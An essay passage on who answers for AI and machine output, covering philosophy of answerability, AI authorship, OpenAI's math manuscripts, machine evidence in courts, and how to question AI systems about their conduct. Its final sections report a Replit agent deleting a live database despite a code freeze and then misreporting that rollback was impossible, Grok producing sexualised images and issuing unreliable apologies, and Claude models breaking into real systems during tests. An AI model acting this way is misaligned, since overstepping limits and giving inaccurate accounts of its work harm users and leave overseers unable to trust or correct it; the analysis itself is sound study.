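If nobody is responsible for what a machine has done, perhaps someone could volunteer to take responsibility. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a military commander could accept blame in advance for whatever her autonomous weapons do. Maximilian Kiener objects that blame requires fault. If the commander did nothing wrong, blaming her is inappropriate even if she agreed to it, and if she did do something wrong, she is to blame with or without the agreement.

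Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable simply by declaring that they are. They would then be obliged to explain what happened and, where appropriate, to apologise, check on the people affected and take precautions. People already create obligations by promising. On David Owens's account, promises bind because people have an interest in controlling what others owe them. Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest in being owed an answer, even after the harm has happened. Only people involved in developing or using the system can take this on, since a passer-by who claimed responsibility might well insult the victims. Kiener thinks that volunteering can be a moral duty, at least if the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully take responsibility. But people may still not volunteer, so he suggests making it a condition of some jobs.

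A company could appoint a pharmacist to answer for its chatbot's drug advice. If the chatbot told a patient that ibuprofen was safe, she would owe the patient an explanation, but accepting responsibility for the advice wouldn't give her a reason to believe it. She would still have to look into it, and might only be able to withdraw it. Even that would give the patient more than a warning under the chat window does.

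In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the difficulty is that too many people are responsible, not that nobody is. On this view, a person is morally answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against that sort of harm, even if she did everything right. Kiener's main example, taken from Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. Kiener thinks that the parents may ask the driver to explain himself, and that the driver would wrong them by walking away. Shoemaker denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgment.

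Kiener then imagines a self-driving car that crashes in fog. Carol designed the software, which mistook a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and sped up. Dan, the owner, had fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. Neither was at fault, and neither contribution alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds both answerable for the whole crash, because a person either is answerable or isn't, and either of them would wrong the victims by not answering for it. Someone who contributed less may have a weaker obligation to answer.

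Kiener uses the lorry driver to argue that his view best explains what people owe each other after an accident, but he says the argument isn't decisive. The driver might owe the parents sympathy and an account of what happened out of decency, without being responsible for the death. If Kiener is right, though, the patient could ask many people, including the engineers who trained the model, the staff who tested it and the managers who released it. They could explain their own decisions, but probably none of them could give her a reason to believe the advice. His later view also makes the earlier proposal less necessary, since these people would be answerable without volunteering. A volunteer could still be useful because the patient would know whom to ask first.

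### A duty to tell the truth

Kiener's condition applies only to people who already had an obligation to guard against the harm. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, looked for such an obligation in European law and found that duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state bodies, and rarely to private companies. They propose a new duty for companies that provide language models.

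Their main concern is careless speech, their term for slight inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers that a model presents confidently. They think these do more harm than glaring errors because even experts may miss them, and the damage to science, education and public debate builds up over time. Defamation law deals with injury to a particular person's reputation, and the award in *Moffatt* compensated one passenger for one loss, so neither is much help when millions of people each learn something slightly wrong.

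Wachter and colleagues also compared companies' advertisements for their chatbots with their warnings about them. Google invited people to meet its chatbot Bard, since renamed, as a "creative and helpful collaborator", while warning that it might give inaccurate responses. Microsoft likened Bing to a research assistant and told users to check the facts before acting on its answers. These examples, from around 2023 and 2024, show how a company can encourage people to rely on a product and then decline to vouch for it.

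The proposed duty would require providers to reduce careless speech, bring their models closer to reliable sources and represent a wider range of those sources. It would also give the public a say through open, democratic processes. As a partial precedent, Wachter and colleagues cite a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. But the court expected Google to act once it knew about a suggestion, not to check every suggestion in advance. A duty of truth would require more, and someone would have to decide what counts as true where experts disagree.

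The duty would make providers vouch for their systems roughly as the hospital did. A provider could meet it with a model that was right 99% of the time and still have nothing to tell a patient who got a wrong answer. She would need a separate right to an explanation or compensation.

### Names on a paper

Academic publishing already attaches names to claims. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, allows researchers to use AI if they disclose how, but won't accept an AI system as an author because it "cannot take responsibility for the submitted work". Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, takes responsibility here to mean answerability. He agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper, but points out that many human authors can't either.

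Medical research often involves dozens of specialists at several sites. A statistician may barely understand the hypothesis, and the lead author may be unable to check the statistics. The main committee of medical journal editors requires each author to contribute substantially, help write or review the text, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for every part of the work. Levy thinks a great many published authors fail this test. The committee might mean only that authors must make sure someone investigates any problems, but a research coordinator could do that without contributing an idea.

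In his blog post *AI Authorship*, Levy concludes that it is arbitrary for journals to demand of machines what they don't demand of people. In his journal article on the same question, he offers three options. Journals could drop the accountability requirement and perhaps admit AI authors. They could enforce the present rules, which would exclude many people as well as machines. Or they could hold each author accountable only for their own contribution, which would keep most human authors but exclude AI, since it can't answer even for its own part.

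The last option seems best, because it fits what happens when someone finds a mistake. If the error is in the statistics, the lead author can ask the statistician, who can defend the method or admit that it was wrong. If a model did the statistics, its further output may help, but the person who chose to use it still has to decide whether the analysis is sound. Levy is right that no single author can always answer for the whole paper, but it doesn't follow that part of it can have no one to answer for it. His own article ends with a statement naming him as guarantor, solely responsible for its content.

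### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had written, covering 372 groups of related results. According to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant.

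A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company added a note about the gap to each and revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting claims. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

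When a journal retracts a paper, its authors can still defend their claims. OpenAI was both the publisher and the nearest thing to an author, so nobody else had the standing to withdraw the manuscripts if it failed to correct them. The company accepted responsibility for corrections and promised to keep fixing any errors it found. But it also described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that results without a computer-checked proof might be wrong. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, dismissed some of the texts as "AI garbage" and told journalists he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. This suggests he read them partly because they came from OpenAI, so its name gave them some credibility whether or not the company intended it.

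About 42% of the main results had a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If each group had one main result, about 216 had no Lean proof. If each of these had a 98% chance of being right and mistakes were independent, the chance that all 216 were right would be about 1%. OpenAI could therefore vouch for the batch as mostly sound, but it could hardly assert every result in it.

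Ordinary authors are in a similar position when they stand by each sentence of a book but admit in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. If a reader questions a sentence, though, the author can usually defend or retract it. OpenAI can do the same for a proof only if somebody there understands it, or can get the model to explain it and check the explanation. Outsiders can't question the model because the company hasn't released it.

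Confidence in an answer is a poor substitute for checking it. In February 2026, OpenAI published attempts at ten research problems in a challenge called First Proof. It acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, experts then rejected one submission that OpenAI had been confident about.

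Lean would catch a sign error that broke a formalised proof, but it can't check whether the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. If someone accidentally wrote a theorem about even primes greater than 2, Lean would accept a proof that all of them are divisible by 17, because there aren't any. A person still has to read the formal statement and its definitions.

| Possible mistake | Does a Lean proof rule it out? | Who can find it |
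|---|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Yes, in the formal version | The computer |
| The formal statement isn't the advertised theorem | No | A mathematician who reads the statement and definitions |
| The written proof differs from the formal one | No | A reader who compares them |
| The result borrows earlier ideas without credit | No | Someone who knows the literature |

OpenAI had published ten earlier results in August 2026, each with a Lean proof. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the proofs had no unproven steps. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, a claim that wasn't in the Lean files.

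A computer-checked proof greatly reduces what a person has to vouch for. They can rely on the computer to check hundreds of pages of argument and concentrate on what the theorem states, whether it is new and whether it matters. Judging this for a large batch of manuscripts is still a lot of work. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his field. He told *New Scientist* that seven seemed relevant, and only one had a Lean proof.

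## Machine evidence in court

A court has to reach a verdict on the evidence in front of it, including evidence from machines, while mathematicians can leave a doubtful manuscript until somebody has time to check it. Courts have centuries of practice in testing people's claims, but most of their methods assume that the source of a claim can appear in court and answer questions.

### What a witness goes through

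A witness in an English or American court swears or affirms that she will tell the truth. The side that called her questions her first, and then the other side's lawyer cross-examines her. If she told the police something different, the lawyer can put the earlier statement to her and ask her to explain it.

Suppose the pharmacist testifies that she warned the patient against ibuprofen. In cross-examination, a lawyer can ask for her reasons, such as how she remembers one customer among hundreds and whether she made a note. If she told a colleague that afternoon that she had approved the tablets, the lawyer can press her about the inconsistency, and she will have to withdraw one of the claims or reconcile them. She is answerable for her testimony because a witness who knowingly lies under oath risks prosecution for perjury. One American federal statute leaves some room for retraction. A witness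 who admits in the same proceeding that she lied can escape prosecution under it if she does so before the lie has done much damage or is about to be exposed.

These tests catch liars better than they catch honest people who are wrong. An eyewitness who sincerely identifies the wrong man will swear to it, give her reasons and tell the same story every time. A faulty machine is more like her than like a liar, so it might pass these tests if it could take the stand.

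### Why machine output isn't hearsay

Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the current trial that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. If a neighbour told the police that she saw the defendant's car, prosecutors normally have to call her to testify, because the defence can't cross-examine a police officer's notes, though there are many exceptions. The US Federal Rules of Evidence define a statement as something a person asserts, so on the face of it a machine can't produce hearsay.

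A federal appeals court applied this definition in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Border Patrol agents had arrested Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado near the Mexican border, and prosecutors charged him with re-entering the United States illegally. He said he had been on the Mexican side. An agent testified to recording the coordinates of the arrest on a hand-held GPS device, and prosecutors showed the jury a Google Earth image with a digital tack at those coordinates, north of the border.

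The court compared the satellite image to a photograph, which makes no assertion, but the tack asserted that the coordinates belonged to that spot on the map. If a person had placed the tack and typed its label, it would have been hearsay. But Google Earth places a tack automatically when someone enters coordinates, so the court attributed the assertion to the program rather than a person and found no hearsay. Several theories of assertion would reject attributing an assertion to a program, but the result doesn't depend on that attribution. The judges thought that concerns about malfunction or tampering were a matter of authentication, the requirement to show that an item is what the party offering it claims. Lizarraga-Tirado hadn't objected on that ground.

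Another appeals court had reached a similar result about blood tests in *United States v. Washington* (2007). A laboratory's machines had found alcohol and the drug PCP in a driver's blood. The laboratory's director testified, but the technicians who ran the machines didn't. The court held that the raw data were the machines' statements and not the technicians', so the driver had no right to cross-examine the technicians about them.

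Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, gives another reason why the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply to AI. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal rules, writes that the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, which nobody can carry out on an AI process. This is a rather weak justification, because courts often exclude a dead person's statements precisely because that person can't be cross-examined. It works better as a practical point, since a rule requiring parties to bring the machine to court for cross-examination would permanently exclude its output, however reliable.

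### How a machine can mislead

Lawyers distrust hearsay because the absent speaker may have lied, been ambiguous, misperceived what happened or forgotten it, and the jury can't tell which. In "Machine Testimony" (2017), the law professor Andrea Roth argued that the output of some machines carries similar hidden dangers, but the definition of hearsay doesn't cover it.

Her argument concerns machines that make claims of their own. An email system only carries what a person wrote, so that person remains the source. A program that calculates how strongly a DNA sample points to a suspect produces a claim that its operator may be unable to evaluate and that its programmer never considered. Questioning the operator or the programmer can uncover some mistakes, but even an honest programmer may not know about a bug.

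A machine can be designed to produce false output, which is the counterpart of a person lying. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution during it. The readings misled regulators, although nobody lied to them at the moment of the test. A machine's output can also be ambiguous. A face-recognition program might print "92% match", and a juror might take this to mean that there is a 92% chance the person in the image is the defendant. A system may also make errors because it learned from examples unlike the case at hand or works from a file that has lost some of its data, much as a person misperceives or forgets.

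Comparing machines to witnesses is useful mainly because it changes what a court asks for. The problems described so far could also be called unreliability, as when a thermometer hanging in the sun gives a false reading and nobody questions its credibility. But a machine with a good overall record can still be wrong about one defendant, for a reason that someone could find by looking. Roth wants the other side to have tools for testing machine output, such as access to the machine before trial and the chance to show the jury its earlier, inconsistent outputs. She doesn't want courts to start excluding the output as hearsay. She also argues that some machines could count as "witnesses against" a defendant, whom the US Constitution gives defendants the right to confront. That argument is harder to make, and defendants could use most of her tools even if courts rejected it.

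### Four substitutes for cross-examination

New York City's medical examiner developed a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool, or FST, for samples that mix several people's DNA, such as a swab from a gun that three people have handled. It computed a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(DNA results | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | a stranger contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are a thousand times more probable if the suspect contributed than if a stranger did. It doesn't mean the odds are a thousand to one that he handled the gun, because those odds also depend on the other evidence. The program calculated a ratio for each of several locations in the genome and multiplied them.

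The laboratory used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For over five years, defence teams who asked to have an expert examine its code were refused. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on Furman's committee, ordered disclosure in a federal gun case. The defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, found a function the laboratory hadn't disclosed, which discarded a location if the DNA variants found there were, taken together, very common in the population.

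Suppose an innocent man's ratios at four locations are 4, 5, 2 and 0.02. Their product is 0.8, which points very slightly away from him. If the program discards the fourth location, the product becomes 40, and the same swab counts against him.

Courts have four main substitutes for cross-examining a program like this. The first is a validation study, in which testers run the program on samples whose contributors they know. FST had passed one, and state regulators had approved it. But validation covers only the version tested, and the laboratory changed the program afterwards. In "The Right to Confront Your Accusers", Jeanna Matthews and colleagues (2019) reexamined the samples from the laboratory's own study. The function took effect in 104 of the 439 samples (23.7%), and it skewed the results towards wrongly including people whose DNA wasn't there.

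The function was discovered through access to the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Adams could see from the code what the program did, but not how much difference the function made. Measuring that required further runs, with and without the function.

Rerunning FST on the same data would not have exposed its mistake, because the program had no random element and would have produced the same result. Repeating a run can help with programs that use random sampling, since widely scattered results are a warning. Running a different program on the same data can reveal more. In a New York murder case that ended in an acquittal in 2016, a program called STRmix linked the defendant to DNA from under the victim's fingernails, while a competing program, TrueAllele, gave an inconclusive result. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state's laboratory hadn't validated the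 program for its own use.

The last substitute is an expert who explains the system. Lawyers can cross-examine her properly, but only about what she knows. An expert who had relied on FST's published description would have left the extra function out of her testimony without knowing it.

These substitutes would have different strengths if the evidence came from a language model. A court would learn little from the source code without the weights, but much more from repeat runs. If a model concludes in eight runs out of ten that two signatures match, a party who shows the jury only one of the eight is hiding the important fact that the model did not reach that conclusion in the other two. It would also matter which model version produced the output and whether anyone had kept a copy.

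### The Post Office and its tills

In the worst known case of courts trusting software over people, British courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on records from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The Post Office itself brought most of these prosecutions. It had run its branches on Horizon, which the technology company Fujitsu supplied, since about 2000. The subpostmasters who ran local branches were mostly self-employed, and their contracts made them liable for losses. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the branch had less, the Post Office demanded the difference, and in many cases it prosecuted the subpostmaster for theft, fraud or false accounting.

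One fault shows how a false shortfall could arise. In 2015, a subpostmistress from Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The system showed a transfer of £32,000 instead of £8,000, so the accounts were wrong by £24,000.

Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, stood trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. She denied it, and nobody had seen her take money. The prosecution's case rested on Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. The defence's expert could suggest ways the system might have gone wrong, but he needed data that the Post Office and Fujitsu held, and the defence obtained only part of it. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison.

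Misra had to give reasons for the shortfall, and prosecutors could question her about any inconsistency in her account. Horizon's figures were not tested in any comparable way. A barrister advising the Post Office concluded in 2013 that the engineer had known of bugs in the system and hadn't disclosed them to the courts. The engineer later told a public inquiry that he hadn't understood what the law required of an expert witness. Either way, the jury heard an expert explain the system without learning what it needed to know.

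In December 2019, after hundreds of subpostmasters had sued, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021. Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in 2024.

These trials relied on a legal presumption that computers work properly. Until 2000, a party who relied on a computer record in an English criminal trial had to show that the computer had been operating properly. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law, thought this requirement was burdensome and of little use, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. Parliament repealed the requirement, and courts fell back on an older presumption that a mechanical instrument was working properly unless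 there is evidence that it wasn't.

A defendant can rebut the presumption, but she has to produce evidence of a fault, and the records of faults usually belong to whoever runs the system. The presumption also invites people to judge a shortfall by the system's accuracy across all balances, even though prosecutors only look at the ones with money missing. Suppose that 12,000 branches balance their accounts every month, and that Horizon creates a large false shortfall in one balance out of 10,000. It's then right 99.99% of the time and still produces about 14 false shortfalls a year. If large thefts are equally rare, the software causes about half of the large shortfalls that investigators see.

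"Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence" (2021), by the barrister Paul Marshall and colleagues, proposed that the party relying on a system should first disclose its known bugs, error reports and records of changes. If that disclosure were inadequate or raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the system was reliable. The work would fall to the party that has the records, and courts would not need to hold a hearing about every routine system, such as a cash register.

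In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption. It wanted to concentrate on software-generated evidence and leave out breathalyser readings and material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. The consultation closed that April with the presumption still in force. The distinction between generating and recording is sensible but hard to apply, since Horizon both recorded what a clerk typed in and calculated what the branch owed.

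### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party who calls an expert to show that the expert's opinion will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied. But the rule covers witnesses, so it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers an AI system's output through a technician who, as Furman puts it, merely "pressed the button". The party could then put an expert opinion before the jury without meeting the standards for experts.

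Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to close this loophole. A party offering machine output without an expert would have to meet the standards for expert testimony if the output would count as such testimony coming from a person. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department voting against. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers. Public comment opened on 15 August 2025 and closed on 16 February 2026.

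Furman reports that of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, three supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. According to the National Law Review, the American Association for Justice feared that the rule would burden routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also objected to the breadth, and argued that the rule would probably encourage the unreliable evidence it was meant to keep out. Others worried that parties with little money couldn't afford the experts they would need.

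Some critics wanted standards designed for machines. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing, one objected to translating "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a world of models and algorithms. But separate standards would, as Furman explains, make the test for the same output depend on whether an expert presented it. Still, the critic has a point, because "reliable application of the methods" suits a toxicologist who might have skipped a step better than a neural network that does the same kind of calculation every time. For the network, the main question is usually whether the case resembles the ones on which people tested it.

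On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance the rule. It considered three redrafts. One always required an expert to show the judge that the output was reliable. Another required an expert at the trial as well, so that there would be someone to cross-examine. Members preferred the third, which ordinarily required an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but let a judge accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, in exceptional circumstances.

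The redraft also requires advance notice to the other side and replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence". It no longer exempts simple instruments, but it does exempt facts that judges can accept without proof, such as distances on Google Maps. In an accompanying note, the committee advises judges to consider, among other things, whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anybody can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access to the system. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, judges should usually exclude the evidence, although an expert can overcome this by describing the training and showing a low error rate.

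Even so, the jury might never see the expert. She could satisfy the judge before the trial, perhaps in writing, and the party could then show the jury only the output. The committee admits that the lack of cross-examination is a concern. It suggests that opponents bring their own experts or point to inconsistent outputs, and that judges warn jurors not to assume an output is reliable because a machine produced it.

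According to Furman's account of the May meeting, the two sides disagreed sharply about whether the problem exists. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department said it had yet to appear in court, and that judges could already demand experts if they needed them. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. Her example was Cellebrite, a tool that copies the contents of phones. She said a plain copy may need no expert, but feeding it into an AI tool to find patterns or work out who is connected to whom produces an opinion. Roth, who had helped develop the rule from the beginning, added that a judge could currently admit such an analysis through an ordinary witness without any scrutiny under Rule 702.

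Owens and Roth have the stronger argument. A shortage of objections is poor evidence that there is nothing to object to, because a defendant may not know that software drew the conclusion, or may lack the means to show that it was wrong. In 2010, people could have defended Horizon in much the same way, by pointing to how few objections there were.

But the redraft might not have helped Misra. It defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. Horizon added and subtracted, so it probably falls outside that definition. The published draft might have covered Horizon, because one could argue that "£74,000 is missing" is a conclusion an accountant would normally have to defend. If the committee narrowed the rule to answer the complaint about breadth, it would leave out the kind of software that has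 done the most proven harm in court. The new definition may also be too broad elsewhere, since a thermostat makes decisions that affect a real environment.

Definitions were again a problem when the committee heard from expert panels in Boston on 15 October 2026. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. They also discussed a second proposal, on deepfakes (fabricated recordings or images that are hard to tell from real ones). A party alleging a deepfake would first have to produce some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 of the 931 judges who answered a survey had encountered such a challenge.

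After the panels, Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules, including Rule 707. Before the autumn, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had already estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. Until a new rule takes effect, a judge who doubts a machine's conclusion has to work with the existing rules.

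### Ontario's draft rules

Ontario is moving faster, though only for civil cases. A subcommittee under Justice Peter Lauwers consulted lawyers in 2025, revised its proposals heavily and sent them to the province's attorney general. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes the revised proposals, relying on a summary by Lauwers. If a party acknowledges that an AI system produced its evidence, the judge may require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to support the output's validity and reliability. If the court finds that a party offered AI-generated material without disclosing that AI generated it, the material is presumed inadmissible.

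| | Rule 707 as published | Rule 707 as redrafted | Ontario's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Federal, civil and criminal | Federal, civil and criminal | Ontario, civil only |
| Evidence covered | Machine output that would be expert opinion from a person | The same, if it comes from artificial intelligence | Anything an AI system produced, in whole or in part |
| What the party has to show | Reliability, by the standards for experts | The same, ordinarily through an expert | Whatever the judge requires about the system and its reliability |
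| AI use that the party conceals | Not covered | Left to the separate deepfake proposal | Presumed inadmissible once the court finds it |

The Ontario approach gives judges more discretion, which makes it easier to adapt but harder to predict. Judges also don't have to decide whether an output resembles expert testimony. According to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026), by a member of the subcommittee, the Toronto Lawyers' Association raised the familiar objection that existing rules could already deal with AI. The final text was still pending on 18 November 2026.

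Lauwers is particularly concerned about prompts. He told Wilbur that asking an AI system to compare a worker's productivity with that of her colleagues will produce a materially different result from asking it to compare her lack of productivity. An employer could try both wordings and show the court only the more damaging answer. But prompts can reveal a lawyer's strategy, which legal privilege may protect. The draft therefore lets a party withhold its prompts from the other side, but the judge may then refuse to admit the output.

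Courts treat a witness who won't explain how she knows something in much the same way. Giving the worker access to the same model version would be fairer still, because she could then ask the question several times in her own words and show the judge how much the answer changes.

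## Asking AI systems about their own conduct

People ask chatbots what they did and why, without the limits that courts place on leading questions, and often treat the reply as a confession. In an early case from May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. He refused to give credit for those it said it had written, and some students had to wait for their diplomas while the university investigated.

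ChatGPT had no access to other people's conversations, so it couldn't check whether it had written the students' work. When a Reddit user gave it part of the instructor's own doctoral work, it replied that it could have written that too. It would have been better to ask the students and look at the version history of their drafts. The university cleared several of the students, and one admitted using ChatGPT in the course.

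Suppose ChatGPT were asked whether it wrote each essay in a class, and it answered "yes" for 90% of those it had written and 80% of those it hadn't. If half the class had cheated, a "yes" would raise the probability that a student had cheated from 50% to only 53%.

### How the question shapes the reply

Asking an AI system "Why did you delete my files?" presupposes that it deleted them, unlike asking "Did you write this?", which leaves open whether it did. The presupposition becomes part of the context from which the model produces its reply. Text that follows such a question usually explains or apologises for the deletion rather than disputing it, and sycophancy can strengthen this tendency.

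Leading questions affect people too. In two experiments reported in 1974, the psychologists Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. In the first, students asked about cars that "smashed into" each other gave an average of about 41 miles an hour, compared with 34 for those whose question said "hit". In the second, with different students, Loftus and Palmer asked a week later whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 32% of the "smashed into" group said they had seen some, compared with 14% of the "hit" group. These students had at least seen the accident, while a chatbot with no record of an event in its context has little to go on except the question.

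One way to test an AI system's admissions is to accuse it of things it didn't do. Suppose an agent apologises for 90 of 100 real deletions and 60 of 100 invented ones. If real and invented deletions are equally common, an apology makes it 60% likely that the deletion happened. Now suppose that, when asked only to list what it changed, the agent reports 70 of the real deletions and 5 of the invented ones. The neutral question produces fewer admissions, but each is much better evidence, because a reported deletion is 93% likely to have happened.

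### The agent that "panicked"

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes code and runs commands. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent shouldn't change anything, but it deleted his live database. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent replied "when pushed" that it had "panicked", run commands without permission and made "a catastrophic error in judgment". SFist (2025) reports that Lemkin shared screenshots of such replies on X.

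Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the deletion happened. An agent's commands and their results normally stay in its context, so it can report them without any insight into its own workings.

But the agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier state. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback that would also undo database changes. If Lemkin had relied on the agent's reply, he might have given up on recoverable data.

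Nobody could confirm from a log that the agent panicked. Panic is a familiar explanation, because frightened people make rash mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone work out what to repair. Masad's statement was more useful. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, the one serving real users. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development from production, improve its rollback system and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. This explains how the deletion was possible, though not why the model issued the command. Masad had a commercial interest in presenting the problem as solved, but unlike the agent he could order the repairs, and customers could check whether Replit had made them.

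### An apology on request

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. Grok's account then posted an apology at a user's request, and xAI didn't post it itself, according to Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026). The account wrote that it deeply regretted sharing a sexualised image of two young girls and that xAI was "reviewing to prevent future issues". Within a day, the same account had also told people upset by the images to "deal with it", because another user had asked for a defiant refusal to apologise.

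Many news organisations reported the first post, or similar ones, as if someone at the company had spoken. *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* collects examples, including a Newsweek headline saying that Grok had apologised and a CNBC report that Grok was "urgently fixing" the problem. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) also quoted Grok as having identified "lapses in safeguards". IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors* dated the apology to 28 December, the day of the incident, but the post embedded in the article is dated 1 January.

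The apology described one image. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, later reported that Grok had created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. That was the lower bound from separate estimates by the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Many of those images may have come after the apology, but anyone who relied on it to judge the scale of the problem would have been badly misled.

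The company could have answered but said nothing for days. On 3 January, X's safety team posted an official response about Grok generating child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reports that the team blamed users for their prompts and didn't apologise for what Grok could do. The chatbot had generated a promise of an urgent fix, but the people able to order one hadn't announced any.

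Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) argues that Grok can't apologise because it only generates plausible text when someone asks for it. *Grok Can't Apologize* goes further and denies that anything without sentience can perform speech acts. That claim is much more controversial, as the debate about assertion shows. Reporters didn't need to settle it, only to know whether Grok had access to information about xAI's plans and whether anyone at xAI had authorised it to announce them.

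Grok's promise wouldn't justify reporting that a repair was under way, even if xAI should be bound by it, just as Air Canada had to honour what its chatbot told a customer about fares. The Air Canada case would be a good reason to ask xAI whether it stood by the promise.

According to *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images*, such replies depend largely on what the questioner wants to hear. Ars Technica reports a partial counterexample. When dril, a well-known humorist on X, asked Grok to take back the apology and call its critics paedophiles, Grok refused and replied, "my apology stands". But dril had asked for an insult as well as a retraction, and Grok's reply objected to name-calling, so the refusal is weak evidence that Grok would have stood by the apology if asked more politely.

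### When a developer believed its model

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic, the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. The instructions matter for judging the models' conduct, because breaking into a simulated company would harm nobody.

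When diagnosing its cyber incidents, Anthropic first relied on the models' written reasoning as evidence of what they had believed. In September it revised the diagnosis to include recklessness, meaning a tendency to keep working on a task even when that could cause harm. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* quotes the company's admission that it shouldn't have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

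The Claude models wrote this reasoning while they worked, without being asked a leading question, which makes it better evidence than an apology written afterwards. But a model's stated belief may still not be what drives its behaviour, as the experiments on unmentioned hints showed.

For the second diagnosis, Anthropic resampled the transcripts, tested the models outside the original context and analysed their internal activity. Resampling means restarting a model many times from the same point in a transcript and letting it continue. Suppose researchers restart it 100 times just before a break-in and add clear evidence that the target is a real company. If the model stops in 90 of the runs, its belief that it was in a simulation probably mattered. If it still carries out the break-in in 80 of them, that belief explains rather little.

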